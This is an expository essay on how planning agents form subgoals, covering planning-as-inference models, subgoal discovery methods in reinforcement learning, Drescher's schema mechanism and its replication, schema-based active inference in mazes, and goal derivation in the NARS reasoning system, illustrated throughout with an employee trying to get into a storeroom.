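*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* applies planning as inference to a different task. Monkeys saw two targets, then learned from a cue whether to visit them in the order shown or in reverse. Before the cue, neural activity already favoured the order shown. The model reproduces this, and it switches to the opposite plan after a "backward" cue. It favours the order shown only because the researchers gave forward plans a higher prior probability. In both the model and the recordings, "first target" and "second target" each have their own pattern of activity, which is the same in both directions.

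### How likely subgoals change the apparent distance

The 2016 study used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three rods and three disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and cannot put a larger disk on a smaller one. Donnarumma and colleagues drew the puzzle as a graph, with a point for each of the 27 possible arrangements and a line for each of the 39 legal moves. The graph has three clusters of nine points, and a single line joins each pair of clusters.

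The six places at the ends of these connecting roads get a prior of 0.0355, while the six highest-scoring places get 0.0465. Since the agent samples low-scoring places less often, it tends to avoid crossing between clusters. The agent can therefore be more likely to find one route than another with the same number of moves. The researchers describe this as a distance in "problem space" rather than a count of moves.

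People show a similar preference. In an earlier experiment, participants had to solve a puzzle with two shortest solutions, each six moves long. One crossed between clusters once and the other crossed twice. Participants chose the first in 72 per cent of cases. The model's votes also favour it, reaching 72 per cent in the fourth round. That share rises from round to round, so stopping earlier or later would have given a different figure, and the researchers accept that the exact match isn't important. The fact that the model's votes favour the same solution as people do is better evidence.

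The clusters contain smaller clusters, and people take longer to decide on a move that crosses a boundary between larger clusters. The model assigns probabilities of 0.0464, 0.0358 and 0.0355 to crossings at the three levels, from smallest to largest, so it predicts the order correctly. But the probability falls by 23 per cent from the first level to the second and by less than 1 per cent from the second to the third. Predicting how much longer people take would require a further assumption about how these probabilities affect reaction times.

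### When the wrong waypoints come to mind

Some Tower of Hanoi puzzles require a counterintuitive move, such as taking a disk off the rod where it has to end up. To simulate people who struggle with such moves, Donnarumma and colleagues kept the procedure and replaced the prior. The new one favours states that look like the goal:

$$P(s) \propto e^{-d(s,\,\text{goal})}$$

In their tests, the goal is to get all the disks onto the middle rod, and d is the number not yet there. An arrangement with two disks on the middle rod is therefore 7.4 times as likely to come up as a subgoal as one with none there, regardless of how many moves each is from the goal.

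On a puzzle with a best solution of seven moves, the original prior usually led to that solution, and the new one usually led to a solution of nine moves. One arrangement that resembled the goal kept a high probability until the sixth step, although the best route doesn't pass through it. The agent still solved the puzzle, so this subgoal was only inefficient. The consequences can be worse when the first move matters. In another puzzle, the best route begins inside the starting cluster, but a move into a neighbouring cluster makes the arrangement look closer to the goal. An agent that judges moves by that resemblance ends up in the wrong third of the map.

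The researchers used this difference to model an experiment on people with damage to the prefrontal lobe. In the simulated patients, 85 per cent of searches used the appearance-based prior and 15 per cent the original one. The researchers reversed these shares for the simulated healthy group and ran each version 25 times. Both groups usually solved an easy three-move puzzle. On two seven-move puzzles, success fell in both groups, but more steeply among the simulated patients, as it had among the real ones. The simulated patients also found fewer different solutions to the hardest puzzle.

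So people who reason the same way may succeed or fail depending on which subgoals occur to them. The simulation doesn't prove that this explains the patients' failures. The researchers chose the 85 to 15 split themselves, and the real participants solved a version with five disks. A patient who could think only three moves ahead, and judged positions beyond that by appearance, might also do well on the easy puzzle and badly on the others. Donnarumma and colleagues argue convincingly against the simpler explanation that patients follow the best strategy but make more random errors, since random errors wouldn't make counterintuitive moves especially difficult.

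### Short descriptions and easy searches

On the seven-move puzzle, the route that won most often used the last two arrangements before the goal as subgoals, so the agent planned five moves, then one, then one. This is an odd way to divide the problem because a more even split would require less search. A player has at most three legal moves in any arrangement, so an exhaustive search of seven moves covers up to 3⁷ = 2,187 sequences. These subgoals reduce that to 243 + 3 + 3 = 249, whereas dividing the route into two, two and three moves would have reduced it to 9 + 9 + 27 = 45.

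The method does little to favor the more even split because it measures the length of the description. A route of seven moves takes about as long to describe wherever the agent cuts it, since the parts still add up to seven. But the effort of finding the route depends heavily on where the cuts are. A waypoint can thus make planning easier by shortening either the plan or the search for it, and the best waypoint for one may be a poor choice for the other.

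Correa and colleagues base their account on search, whereas they say most earlier accounts treat dividing a task as inferring the structure of the environment or compressing good behaviour. They compared their account with rivals in an experiment with 806 people on 30 small networks of connected points. The amount of computation needed for planning predicted people's choices of subgoal better than the rival accounts did. The results favour search over compression, at least when people choose points on a network.

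But the length of a plan's description seems to matter too. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (2023), participants wrote programs that made a robot walk around and switch on lights. They could shorten a program without changing what the robot did by putting a series of instructions in a subroutine and calling it repeatedly. Participants favoured programs with fewer instructions, as well as programs that made the robot take fewer actions. They also reused subroutines more than a preference for short programs would predict. The screen displayed the number of instructions, which may have encouraged people to keep it low. Still, the experiment suggests that one reason to store a subgoal is that the agent may need the same stretch of plan again, which wouldn't be apparent from a single search.

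### Finding waypoints in past attempts

The Tower of Hanoi agent starts with a complete map, but an agent that learns from experience has only a record of where it has been. It has to pick likely waypoints from that record, and a state can appear often in the record without being a useful waypoint.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov) describes a method that McGovern and Barto published in 2001. The method looks for states that are common in past attempts that reached the goal and never occur in attempts that failed. Such states are often bottlenecks, like a doorway that every successful route passes through. The prior in the Tower of Hanoi study gave bottlenecks relatively low scores, so the two approaches would send an agent to different places.

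If the employee applied this test strictly, she would reject the corridor light, because it was on during 9 of the 74 mornings when she found the door locked.

She would also reject the key, because the lock sometimes jams when she has it. But suppose the door creaks whenever it opens. The creak comes before every successful entry and never occurs on a failed morning, so it passes the test, although playing a recording of a creak would not open the door. The test checks only whether a state separates success from failure, so a state that contributes nothing passes if it reliably accompanies whatever causes the success.

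Demin and Ponomaryov's own method allows for exceptions. Their agent moves around a 25-by-25 grid and has to pick up items in a fixed order, so it can't pick up an item of type 3 until it has one of type 2. It records how often each action has a given result in a given situation and turns these frequencies into rules. At first, the rule "move onto an item of type 3 and you pick it up" often fails, but it becomes reliable if the agent adds the condition that it has already picked up an item of type 2.

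To test a candidate subgoal, the agent calculates how often its best policies reached the goal after it started them. It then calculates the same rate using only the occasions when it had already achieved the candidate state. If the second rate is higher by more than a threshold, which Demin and Ponomaryov set at 0.2, the state becomes a subgoal.

The corridor light would pass this test. The employee's success rate at the door is 0.26 overall and 0.65 when the light is on, a rise of nearly twice the threshold. The count can't distinguish a state that helps from one that shares a common cause with success. The grid is an easier setting because the earlier items must be picked up before the later ones. When there was only one type of item, and so nothing to achieve first, the agent found no subgoals. With three types, an agent that could form any number of subgoals did well after its first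 round of learning, while one that could form only a single subgoal struggled much more.

Demin and Ponomaryov point out two ways their counts can mislead. An agent that starts in an area with unusually many items may learn rules that don't hold elsewhere, and it may keep using them for a long time if their recorded success rates fall slowly. The agent also tends to prefer a state that most of its routes pass through over a rarely reached state that would get it to the goal faster.

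*Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity* (Cheng and Brown, 2024) describes an agent that learns subgoals without counting successes. The agent wanders at random and stores its routes. Whenever a route returns to an earlier state, the agent cuts out the loop, and it then picks subgoals at random from the states that remain. A neural network learns from these examples to propose a subgoal for any starting point and goal. When observations never repeat exactly, as with camera images, the agent treats two states as the same if they are close enough. If this distance is set too high, the whole route counts as a loop and the method fails.

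They judge a subgoal by two measures. If ||a, b|| is the effort of getting from a to b, then for a start s, a goal g and a subgoal m,

$$\text{Optimality} = \frac{\|s,g\|}{\|s,m\| + \|m,g\|} \qquad \text{Equidex} = \frac{\|m,g\| - \|s,m\|}{\|s,m\| + \|m,g\|}$$

An Optimality of 1 means that going through the subgoal adds no detour, and an Equidex of 0 means that the subgoal lies halfway. On a random network and on the four-rooms task, subgoals from routes without loops had higher Optimality than subgoals from complete routes, and both scored far higher than states chosen at random from the whole environment. Average Equidex was close to 0 for all three.

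An idle state remains a candidate here if it lies on a past route and outside any loop. Suppose the employee's desk is 20 steps from the storeroom, and she once went through a kitchen that is 12 steps from her desk and 13 from the storeroom. If she entered the kitchen by one door and left by another, there is no loop to remove. The kitchen has an Optimality of 0.8 and an Equidex of 0.04, so it is a fairly good waypoint by both measures, but going there does not help her get into the storeroom.

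Loop removal can also discard an essential step. If she walks along the corridor, turns off to fetch the key and comes back to the same spot, a record of her positions contains a loop, and cutting it removes the trip to get the key. The agent avoids this mistake only if its state description includes what she is carrying. Cheng and Brown assume that loops are redundant, which is true only when returning to a place means returning to the same situation.

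### The objection about luck

An agent that infers its actions by assuming it will succeed can count too much on luck when outcomes are uncertain and rewards differ in size. Researchers often give an outcome with reward $r$ a weight of $e^r$, because multiplying these weights adds the rewards, as in $e^2 \times e^1 = e^3$. A chain of probabilities can then represent the total reward over many steps.

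Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of a reward of 3 and an 80 per cent chance of nothing. The gamble is worth 0.6 on average, so the certain reward is better. But the average of $e^r$ for the gamble is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20.09 = 4.82, compared with 2.72 for the certain reward. An agent that starts with no preference and infers its action from these weights gives the gamble a probability of 64 per cent.

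The agent goes wrong because it revises its beliefs about the world along with its beliefs about its own actions. Once it assumes success, it infers that the gamble pays off 83 per cent of the time, although the real figure is 20. Sergey Levine argued in a 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, that the agent should hold its model of the world fixed and let the assumption of success change only its choice of action. The gamble then keeps its 20 per cent chance of paying off, and the agent averages the rewards before it applies the exponential.

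| How the agent weighs its options | Certain reward of 1 | 20% chance of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average of e to the reward | 2.72 | 4.82 |
| e to the average reward | 2.72 | 1.82 |

With the weights in the last row, the agent takes the certain reward 60 per cent of the time. It gambles the other 40 per cent of the time because Levine's method also gives some value to varied behaviour. If both rewards were ten times as large, it would take the certain one 98 per cent of the time.

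Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues use another remedy in *What type of inference is planning?* They multiply the rewards by a number λ before applying the exponential. As λ approaches zero, the options end up ranked by their ordinary averages. In this example, the certain reward ranks first when λ is below about 0.45. Without such a correction, the agent's choice depends on the units used to measure its rewards.

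*What type of inference is planning?* points out that researchers also mean different things by inference. Suppose one plan can succeed in nine ways, each with a 10 per cent chance, and another in only one way, with a 20 per cent chance. An agent that looks for the single most likely successful course of events picks the second plan, while an agent that adds up the chances of all the ways of succeeding picks the first, which works 90 per cent of the time.

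The objection affects waypoints in a less predictable world, but not the Tower of Hanoi results, because a legal move in that puzzle always works. If the employee has no key and assumes that she got into the storeroom anyway, the probability that the caretaker came early rises from 20 to 69 per cent. Waiting by the door looks like a good first step if she plans with the higher figure, whereas if she keeps to 20 per cent, she goes to look for the key.

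## The view that subgoals belong to learned schemata

In *Made-Up Minds*, Drescher treats subgoals as products of the agent's learned schemata. The agent keeps these schemata when a particular goal disappears and can derive new subgoals from them later.

The idea goes back to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied his own three children in their first years. *Suggestions for Genetic A. I* (Drescher, 1980), an early sketch of the system, retells one of his observations. A newborn gropes for the nipple in a disorderly way. After many feeds, the infant turns left when the nipple touches the left cheek, so the touch has become a clue that turning left will work.

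### From a bare grasp to a useful schema

Drescher's schema is a prediction that if its context holds and the agent takes its action, its result will follow. Its reliability is the share of such occasions on which the result followed, weighted toward recent ones. A schema isn't an instruction to act, and it makes no prediction for when its context doesn't hold.

Drescher tested the idea on a simulated robot. Ramstad (1993), in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, describes the robot's world and reports an attempt to rebuild the system. The robot has a body, one hand and an eye, and lives on a seven-by-seven grid. Its ten actions are moving its hand in four directions, shifting its gaze in four directions, and opening and closing its hand. About 140 on-off sensors register such things as where the hand is, what touches it and which parts of the view contain an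 object. The program starts with one schema for each action, with no context or result, and has no information about which sensors concern the hand and which concern the eye.

The program fills in the gaps by a method called marginal attribution. To find an action's results, it compares how often a sensor switches on after that action with how often it switches on after other actions. Suppose the robot grasps 100 times and takes other actions 100 times. It is holding an object after 12 of the grasps and after none of the other actions. Because the robot holds an object only after grasping, even though grasping rarely works, the program adds a new schema with grasping as the action and holding an object as the result.

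To find contexts, the program looks only at the grasps and compares those that succeeded with those that failed. Suppose an object was touching the robot's fingers before 15 of the 100 grasps, and all 12 successes were among those 15. The program adds a more specific schema: if touching an object, grasp, then holding it. Its reliability is 80 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for its parent. In the other three cases the hand was already closed, so it couldn't take hold of anything.

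Marginal attribution first finds a rare effect and then looks for the conditions that make it common. This order keeps the search small, since there are far too many combinations of context, action and result to test them all. A program that looked only for reliable effects would have dismissed grasping, which produced its effect only 12 per cent of the time.

### How schemata supply subgoals

If the goal is to hold an object, the program can look for a schema with that result. The context of that schema, touching an object, becomes a subgoal. If another schema results in touching an object, its context becomes an earlier subgoal. The program works backwards in this way until it reaches a context that is already true.

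Long chains of schemata are fragile because each schema can fail. Ramstad's program counts a state as reachable if a chain of at most five schemata leads to it and their reliabilities multiply to at least 0.75. Five schemata that each work 95 per cent of the time meet this threshold, with a product of 0.77, but at 90 per cent each the product is only 0.59.

If a storeroom has two locks, one schema may lead to having the first key and another to having the second, but neither has the result "both keys", which is the context for opening the door. Drescher's program starts tracking a combination of results only when a reliable schema has it as a context, because that is when a chain might need it. There would be too many combinations to track them all.

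Once the program has learned how to bring about a state, it can create a composite action named after that state. "Hand in view" can then serve as a single action in other schemata, although carrying it out may take several movements. The program selects whichever chain of movements is most likely to reach the state from where the robot is now. A state with its own composite action is the closest thing in the system to a stored subgoal, because the agent can aim at it as easily as it can move its hand.

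Chaining can also turn accurate predictions into a bad plan. The employee could learn that flipping the switch turns on the corridor light, and that trying the handle when the light is on gets her in 65 per cent of the time. Both schemata match her experience, but the plan that chains them works only 26 per cent of the time, because the light doesn't unlock the door. In marginal attribution, the agent tests an action by taking it, but only observes whether a context holds. Chaining then treats that context as something the agent can usefully produce.

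Composite actions partly remedy this. Each new composite action gets its own bare schema, so the program can compare what happens when it brings about the state with what happens when it doesn't. For "light on", the rate of getting into the room would be 26 per cent either way, so the program would find no link between turning the light on and getting in. But it would still have the schema with the light as its context, at 65 per cent, and could chain through that schema until enough failed attempts had lowered the figure.

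Drescher's program can also invent a sensor for something it can't observe. Trying the handle without a key works on only 26 mornings in 100, but if it worked a minute ago, it will probably work again, because the caretaker is still in the building. When a schema is unreliable overall but tends to succeed again after a success, the program creates what Drescher calls a synthetic item. Here, the item would mean "trying the handle would work now" and would stand in for the caretaker. This is a narrow answer to the question Yudkowsky left open of how a machine could come up with a cause it has never observed, because a synthetic item stands only for whatever makes one schema succeed. The program would need further learning to connect the item with the light.

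### Value that comes and goes, and value that stays

Drescher distinguishes three kinds of value. Primitive value is built in, like the worth of food to an animal. A state has instrumental value only while it lies on a path to a current goal. A state has delegated value if it has tended to lead to good states, and it keeps that value even when the agent has no plan that uses it.

The key to an emptied storeroom has no instrumental value, but keys in general may keep some delegated value for the employee, because having keys has often been useful. This helps an agent that can't foresee all its future goals. For example, the employee may pick up a master key she finds on the floor before she knows which door she will need to open.

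*An Embodied Mechanism for Autonomous Action Selection and Dynamic Motivation* (McCauley, 2005) extends Drescher's system with an explicit way to calculate delegated value. The program passes desirability backwards from goals through the schemata that lead to them, taking each schema's reliability into account. Whenever it finds a new kind of result, it creates a learned goal for that state. It then tracks the most desirable schema available when the state is on and the most desirable one available when it is off. The difference in desirability between the two determines the state's delegated value.

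If being in the storeroom is worth 100, trying the handle is worth 65 when the light is on and 12 when it is off. The light's delegated value would be based on the difference, 53. The difference for the key is 69, so the two look almost equally worth having, although switching on the light achieves nothing. The calculation compares times when a state happened to be on with times when it was off, so it measures how well the state predicts success rather than the effect of bringing it about. A spurious subgoal with delegated value is harder to get rid of than one with only instrumental value, because it remains when the current goal is gone.

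### Ramstad's twenty runs

Drescher's program ran on more than four thousand processors of a Connection Machine, a parallel computer. His thesis and his book each report results from a single run. Ramstad wanted to know whether those results came from the published ideas or from unknown details of the original code. He wrote a new version from the published descriptions, asked Drescher about points they left unclear, and ran it twenty times on an ordinary workstation. Each run lasted for 10,000 steps or until it used up its space for schemata or combinations of sensors, and none ended before step 7,000.

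All twenty runs produced the schema "grasp, then hand closed". Nineteen produced "grasp, then holding something", and eighteen then added the context of touching an object. Nine produced a schema Ramstad hadn't expected, "if the hand is open, grasp, then hand closed". In this world a closed hand springs open after three steps, so if the robot grasps when its hand is already closed, the grasp has no effect and the hand may open straight afterwards. The program had learned this from its statistics.

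Ramstad divided Drescher's results into 22 categories. Ten of them depend on composite actions, which his version couldn't carry out. He reproduced eleven of the other twelve. In the remaining category, a sensor that is on goes off after the robot moves its hand or eye. No run produced a schema with the sensor in both its context and its result, though simpler versions without the context appeared.

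These runs are good evidence that marginal attribution works in this small world, but they don't test how schemata supply subgoals. Ramstad's program reported when it would have created a composite action but never created one. He also left out value, and his robot chose actions at random. Had he tested subgoals, he would have had little to compare his results with, because he found no analysis in Drescher's thesis or book of how well the original program reached valued states.

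Choosing actions at random also made learning easier. If a robot grasps only when an object is already in reach, the effects of grasping are hard to separate from the effects of whatever else is true at those moments. Ramstad's robot grasped on a tenth of all steps, whatever the situation, so comparing steps with and without grasping was close to a randomised experiment. An agent that pursues goals loses some of this advantage.

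### Links found by chance

Ten actions and about 140 sensors make about 1,400 pairs to compare. Suppose, for illustration, that the program wrongly links 5 per cent of unrelated pairs. If no pairs were related, it would still find about 70 links. If 100 pairs were related and it found them all, it would also find 65 false links, so 39 per cent of its discoveries would be wrong. The search for contexts adds about half a million comparisons for 3,600 schemata, because the program checks every sensor again for each schema that has a result.

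Ramstad's program uses a stricter test. It keeps a counter for each pair and alternates between steps with the action and steps without it. The counter rises by 2 when the sensor switches on with the action and falls by 3 when it switches on without it. The program creates a new schema when the counter reaches its maximum of 15. If the action makes no difference, rises and falls are about equally likely, but the falls are larger, so the counter tends to drift back towards zero.

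A counter can still fill by luck. Eight rises in a row are enough to fill it, and an unrelated pair has about a 1 in 256 chance of producing them, so about five of 1,400 unrelated pairs would pass on their first eight changes. The program keeps testing the others, and a counter for an unrelated pair would fill after roughly 270 counted changes on average. A longer run therefore gives more chances for error as well as more evidence.

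The reply is that the program keeps revising a schema's reliability after finding a link, and a chance link will usually turn out to be unreliable. Suppose a sensor switches on after 2 per cent of all steps, and a lucky streak leads the program to link it with grasping. The new schema's reliability will soon be about 2 per cent, far too low for any chain to use it. The program never deletes a schema, but a false one like this does little harm beyond taking up space.

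The reply is weaker when the result is common anyway, because reliability measures how often the result follows the action, not how much the action contributes. The robot's view has 25 squares, and only four things can appear in them: the body, the hand and two objects. At least 21 squares are therefore empty at any moment, so a schema predicting that some square will be empty would be right at least 84 per cent of the time on average, whatever its action. Ramstad found many reliable schemata of the form "if this square is empty, look forward, then that square is empty", and took them as signs of an understanding that went beyond simple cause and effect. They do describe the world correctly, but their high reliability is weak evidence of that.

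Some false links last because the agent never meets a counterexample. Ramstad's program sometimes learned that if a certain visual detail is behind the centre of the view, looking back brings a different detail to the centre. The prediction held because the objects the program had seen had both details. It would become less reliable only when the robot met an object with only one of them.

It's hard to say how many chance links the twenty runs contained. Ramstad sorted the schemata into 27 categories, which held an average of about 1,100 schemata per run, and about four in five of these were reliable. But ten of the runs stopped because they had filled all 3,600 places, so most of their schemata lay outside the categories. Some of those involved synthetic items, which he excluded from the analysis. Others may have led to better schemata or arisen by chance. He also drew up many of the categories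 after looking at which schemata had proved reliable, so the four-in-five figure overstates the program's reliability.

An agent can make fewer comparisons by attending only to what matters for its goal. *Goal-dependent Learning*, a chapter on a learner of Drescher's type, tries this in a similar world. While the robot is learning to find objects by sight, for example, the program may update only the 34 sensors for gaze direction and rough vision and allow only the four eye movements. That leaves 136 pairs, and the 5 per cent test would produce about 7 false links instead of 70.

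This restriction creates an error. If the robot never moves its hand while it learns about its eye, the program will learn that the hand is always in the same place, and later plans that involve the hand will fail. *Goal-dependent Learning* addresses this by letting the robot choose from all its actions 10 per cent of the time. The programmer also decides which goals the robot pursues and in what order, so the system learns how to achieve its subgoals but can't invent new ones.

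### An order of goals that carries over to a new maze

Drescher's schemata refer to particular sensors, so knowledge of one place doesn't automatically transfer to another. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) uses "schema" more abstractly, to mean the order in which an agent should visit its goals, without their locations. The paper's agent uses active inference, a framework in which agents choose actions they expect to bring them closer to preferred states and to reduce their uncertainty.

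The agent's task is modelled on an experiment with rodents by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues. A maze has nine wells in three rows of three, and four of the wells are goals, A, B, C and D. A reward appears at A, and each time the animal collects a reward, the next appears at the next goal, returning to A after D. Each new maze has the same cycle but puts the four goals in different wells. An animal that has learned the cycle can head straight back to A as soon as it has found D, even in a new maze.

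The agent learns a map of the maze's 105 locations in advance. The schema is a level above the map and gives the order of the abstract goals, in which B follows A, C follows B, and so on. A grounding likelihood links the schema to the map by giving the probability that each goal is at each location. In a new maze, the agent can keep the map and the schema and learn only the grounding likelihood.

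It does so by counting. When the agent finds a reward while looking for A, it adds 1 to the count for A at that location. It then chooses where to look for A according to

$$P(\text{location } k \mid A) = \frac{e^{\gamma \alpha_k}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma \alpha_j}}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the count for location k and γ determines how strongly the agent relies on the counts. Suppose it has found A once and the other 104 locations all have equal counts. With γ = 1, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of choosing the right location the next time it wants A. With γ = 3 the chance is 16 per cent, and with γ = 10 it is 99.5 per cent.

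Van de Maele and colleagues looked at the first trip from D back to A in each new maze, where knowing the cycle should help most. With γ = 10, an agent that already knew the cycle took the shortest path, while one that had to relearn it in every maze never did. With γ = 1 or 3, knowing the cycle gave no measurable advantage on this trip, partly because an agent that barely relies on its mapping can't benefit much from knowing which goal comes next.

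The main test used 40 mazes, with 10,000 steps in each. A perfect round of four rewards took 32 steps on average, so an ideal agent would collect about 1,250 rewards per maze. The table compares the other agents with the agent that had already learned the cycle from a single maze.

| Agent | What it had learned about the task beforehand | Extra steps per round | Fewer rewards per maze |
|---|---|---|---|
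| Chose subgoals at random | Nothing | 249 | 1,061 |
| No schema, 20 mazes | The goal locations in half the mazes | 81 | 506 |
| No schema, 40 mazes | The goal locations in every maze | 13 | 32 |
| Learned its schema during the test | Nothing | 0.2 | 5 |

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance, so an agent trained on one maze did about as well as one trained on all forty. The agent trained on all forty also failed to settle on a solution in three of the mazes, whereas the agents with a schema solved every maze.

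The agents with a schema did better than the agent trained on 20 mazes partly because they could learn in a new maze. They continued to learn where the goals were during the test, while the other agent did all its learning about the task beforehand. The trip from D to A is a better test of the schema itself, because there the agents differed only in whether they kept the cycle from one maze to the next.

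The agent also needs some memory of its place in the cycle. In a harder version of the task, the second and fourth goals are both at well B, so the agent has to remember whether it came from A or C. Agents that could represent the two visits to B as separate states collected about 390 more rewards per maze than agents that couldn't.

The four goals in this task aren't subgoals in the strictest sense, since the agent gets a reward at each one. The study therefore shows how an agent can store and reuse a sequence of goals, but not how it discovers that an unrewarded state is worth reaching.

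### The match to neural recordings

El-Gaby and colleagues recorded from their animals' medial frontal cortex. Many cells responded to how far the animal had got towards its next goal, whichever goal that was and however long the route. Van de Maele and colleagues found a similar pattern in their agent's estimate of how close it was to its current goal. After they rescaled the estimate for each maze, it rose on every leg of the cycle and dropped when the agent collected the reward.

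This resemblance is only weak evidence for schemata. The estimate comes from the part of the agent that plans routes, which all the agents in the study share, so even the agent that picked its subgoals at random should show the same rise and fall. Van de Maele and colleagues also acknowledge that the signal in their model amounts to distance from the goal.

Another pattern has more to do with the mapping. Some of the animals' cells fired at a fixed distance along the cycle from a particular place. In the model, a group of units tied to one well represents, in order, A, B, C and D in one maze, and C, D, A and B in another maze where that well contains C. The units represent different goals in the two mazes but keep their order, as the cells did.

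The model has units that stand for "goal A" in every maze, but the rodent recordings showed no such cells. Other researchers have reported such goal cells in rhesus monkeys. All these comparisons are qualitative, because the model wasn't fitted to the recordings.

### Reusing the wrong mapping

An employee who starts work in a second building can reuse her schema of getting the key, unlocking the door and going in. If she also keeps her old mapping from its steps to places, she will look for the key in the drawer where it was kept in the first building. Getting the key is still a sound subgoal, but going to that drawer is now a spurious one.

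An agent with a single mapping would be very slow to notice that the reward had moved. Suppose it has collected 300 rewards at A in one maze, about what a good agent gets in 10,000 steps, and enters a new maze with the same counts. Under the study's learning rule, each unrewarded visit adds a total of 0.05 to the counts of the other 104 locations, or about 0.0005 each. From failures alone, the agent would need more than 600,000 unrewarded visits to A before any other location's count caught up. The researchers avoid this problem in the main test by resetting the mapping at the start of every maze.

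A more flexible version keeps several mappings and infers which one applies. The agent reuses an old mapping if it predicts the rewards well, and creates a new one if the selected mapping's expected log-likelihood falls below −5. A random guess among 105 locations would score about −4.65, so the agent creates a new mapping only when the selected one does at least slightly worse than guessing.

This version was no faster when every maze was new, and one variant took about 140 steps longer to reach 95 per cent of the best possible reward rate. When the researchers drew 40 mazes at random from a set of 20, so some repeated, it reached that level about 500 steps sooner than agents with a single mapping. However, the researchers helped it by resetting, at the start of each maze, its beliefs about which mapping applied.

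Van de Maele and colleagues didn't separately test what happens when the agent settles on a wrong mapping. By their rules, missing rewards should make that mapping look less likely, so the agent should switch to another or create a new one. A wrong mapping is most likely when two mazes are nearly alike. If A and B are in the same wells as before and only C has moved, the old mapping predicts two rewards correctly before it fails. The agent that trained on all 40 mazes without a schema may have had a similar problem. It failed in three of them, and the researchers think it probably confused their layouts with others.

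A new mapping can't correct a wrong schema. Piaget distinguished assimilation, fitting a new experience into an existing schema, from accommodation, changing the schema or forming a new one. The agent can only assimilate, because it has just one abstract order of goals. If a maze had five rewarded wells in its cycle, no mapping from four abstract goals would fit.

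## The view that derived goals become motives of their own

Drescher's agent can go on valuing keys when no current plan needs one. Pei Wang goes further with his general-purpose reasoning program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). When NARS derives one goal from another, it handles the new goal independently, so the new goal can remain after the old one is gone. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang contrasts this with a subroutine in an ordinary program, which runs only as part of the routine that called it.

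Wang takes the idea from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1937 about the "functional autonomy" of motives. Wang extends it to all intelligent systems and calls the later stage "goal alienation". By then, achieving the derived goal has little to do with the original goal, and may even keep the system from reaching it.

### Why NARS doesn't tie a goal to its source

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with too little knowledge and too few resources, and he bases a separate argument on each shortage.

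The argument from resources is that NARS would need a lot of time and memory to record how it derived each goal and to consult that record whenever it worked on the goal. It has many goals at once, most of which it derived from others. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), Wang concludes that such a system can't consider every goal in each decision or keep a complete record of how it derived them.

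The argument from knowledge is that even with a complete record, an agent couldn't tell when to drop a derived goal, because the original goal may only be on hold. If painters close the storeroom for a week, the employee will want the key again when the painters leave, and the same key may open a cupboard she needs tomorrow. Faster hardware would weaken the first argument but not this one.

A derived goal doesn't necessarily last. NARS gives each goal a priority, which affects how much attention the goal gets, and discards low-priority goals when it runs short of room. Original goals can fade too, so Hahm, Xu and Wang (2022), in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, suggest entering them again from time to time.

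### From an event to a goal

NARS attaches two numbers to each belief. Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, defines them as

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w} \qquad c = \frac{w}{w + k}$$

where w is the amount of evidence, w⁺ is the part that supports the belief, and k is a constant, here set to 1. The frequency f is the share of favourable evidence, and the confidence c rises towards 1 as evidence accumulates. If the key has got the employee into the storeroom 95 times out of 100, the belief that it works has a frequency of 0.95 and a confidence of 100/101, or 0.99.

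Desire has the same form. In *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, Wang (2012) defines the desire-value of an event as the degree to which the system believes that the event implies D, where D stands for everything the system currently wants. Every event has a desire-value, including those the system never pursues.

Suppose that being in the storeroom has a desire-value of (1.0, 0.9). NARS can chain this with its belief about the key by its rule for deduction:

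$$f = f_1 f_2 \qquad c = f_1 f_2 c_1 c_2$$

The key then has a frequency of 1.0 × 0.95 = 0.95 and a confidence of 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.85. NARS combines the two into an expected desirability, d = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5, which comes to 0.88, where 0.5 is neutral.

NARS pursues an event only if

$$p(d - 0.5) > t$$

where p is the expected plausibility that it has some way to bring the event about, and t is a threshold that sets how cautious it is. The table compares the key with the corridor light, using illustrative values of p. The employee has found the door open on 17 of the 26 mornings when the light was on, so that belief has a frequency of 0.65 and a confidence of 0.96.

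| Event | Desire-value (f, c) | d | p | p(d − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having the key | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Corridor light on | 0.65, 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

With a threshold of 0.1, NARS fetches the key and leaves the switch alone. With a threshold of 0.05, it would pursue both, although the light does nothing to open the door. The deduction rule uses beliefs about which events tend to follow others, and Wang's lecture notes, *NARS as an AGI*, treat causation as a notion the system must learn for each domain. In this example, only the threshold keeps NARS from pursuing a spurious subgoal.

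The formulas can also exclude useful subgoals, because they compare an event with the neutral point rather than with doing nothing. Suppose a worn key works 40 per cent of the time on a door that is otherwise open 5 per cent of the time. The key makes success eight times as likely, but its expected desirability is 0.46, so NARS wouldn't pursue it on that evidence. It also wouldn't start acting on the kind of curiosity that Yudkowsky wanted to protect, which might be useful once in a thousand tries.

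### When two reasons become one number

NARS merges desires for the same event by adding up the evidence behind them. A confidence of 0.85 corresponds to about 5.5 units of evidence. If the key also opens a stationery cupboard that the employee wants equally, the total is 11 units, which raises the confidence of the desire for the key to 0.92 and the key's expected desirability to 0.91.

Now someone empties the storeroom. To correct the merged desire-value, NARS would have to subtract the 5.5 units that came from the storeroom, but the value doesn't show where its units came from. Hahm, Xu and Wang mention that NARS keeps a limited record of a goal's origins, but the merging rule only adds evidence. Wang lists "hesitate", which lowers confidence in a goal, as a possible mental operation for NARS, but the system would still need a reason to use it.

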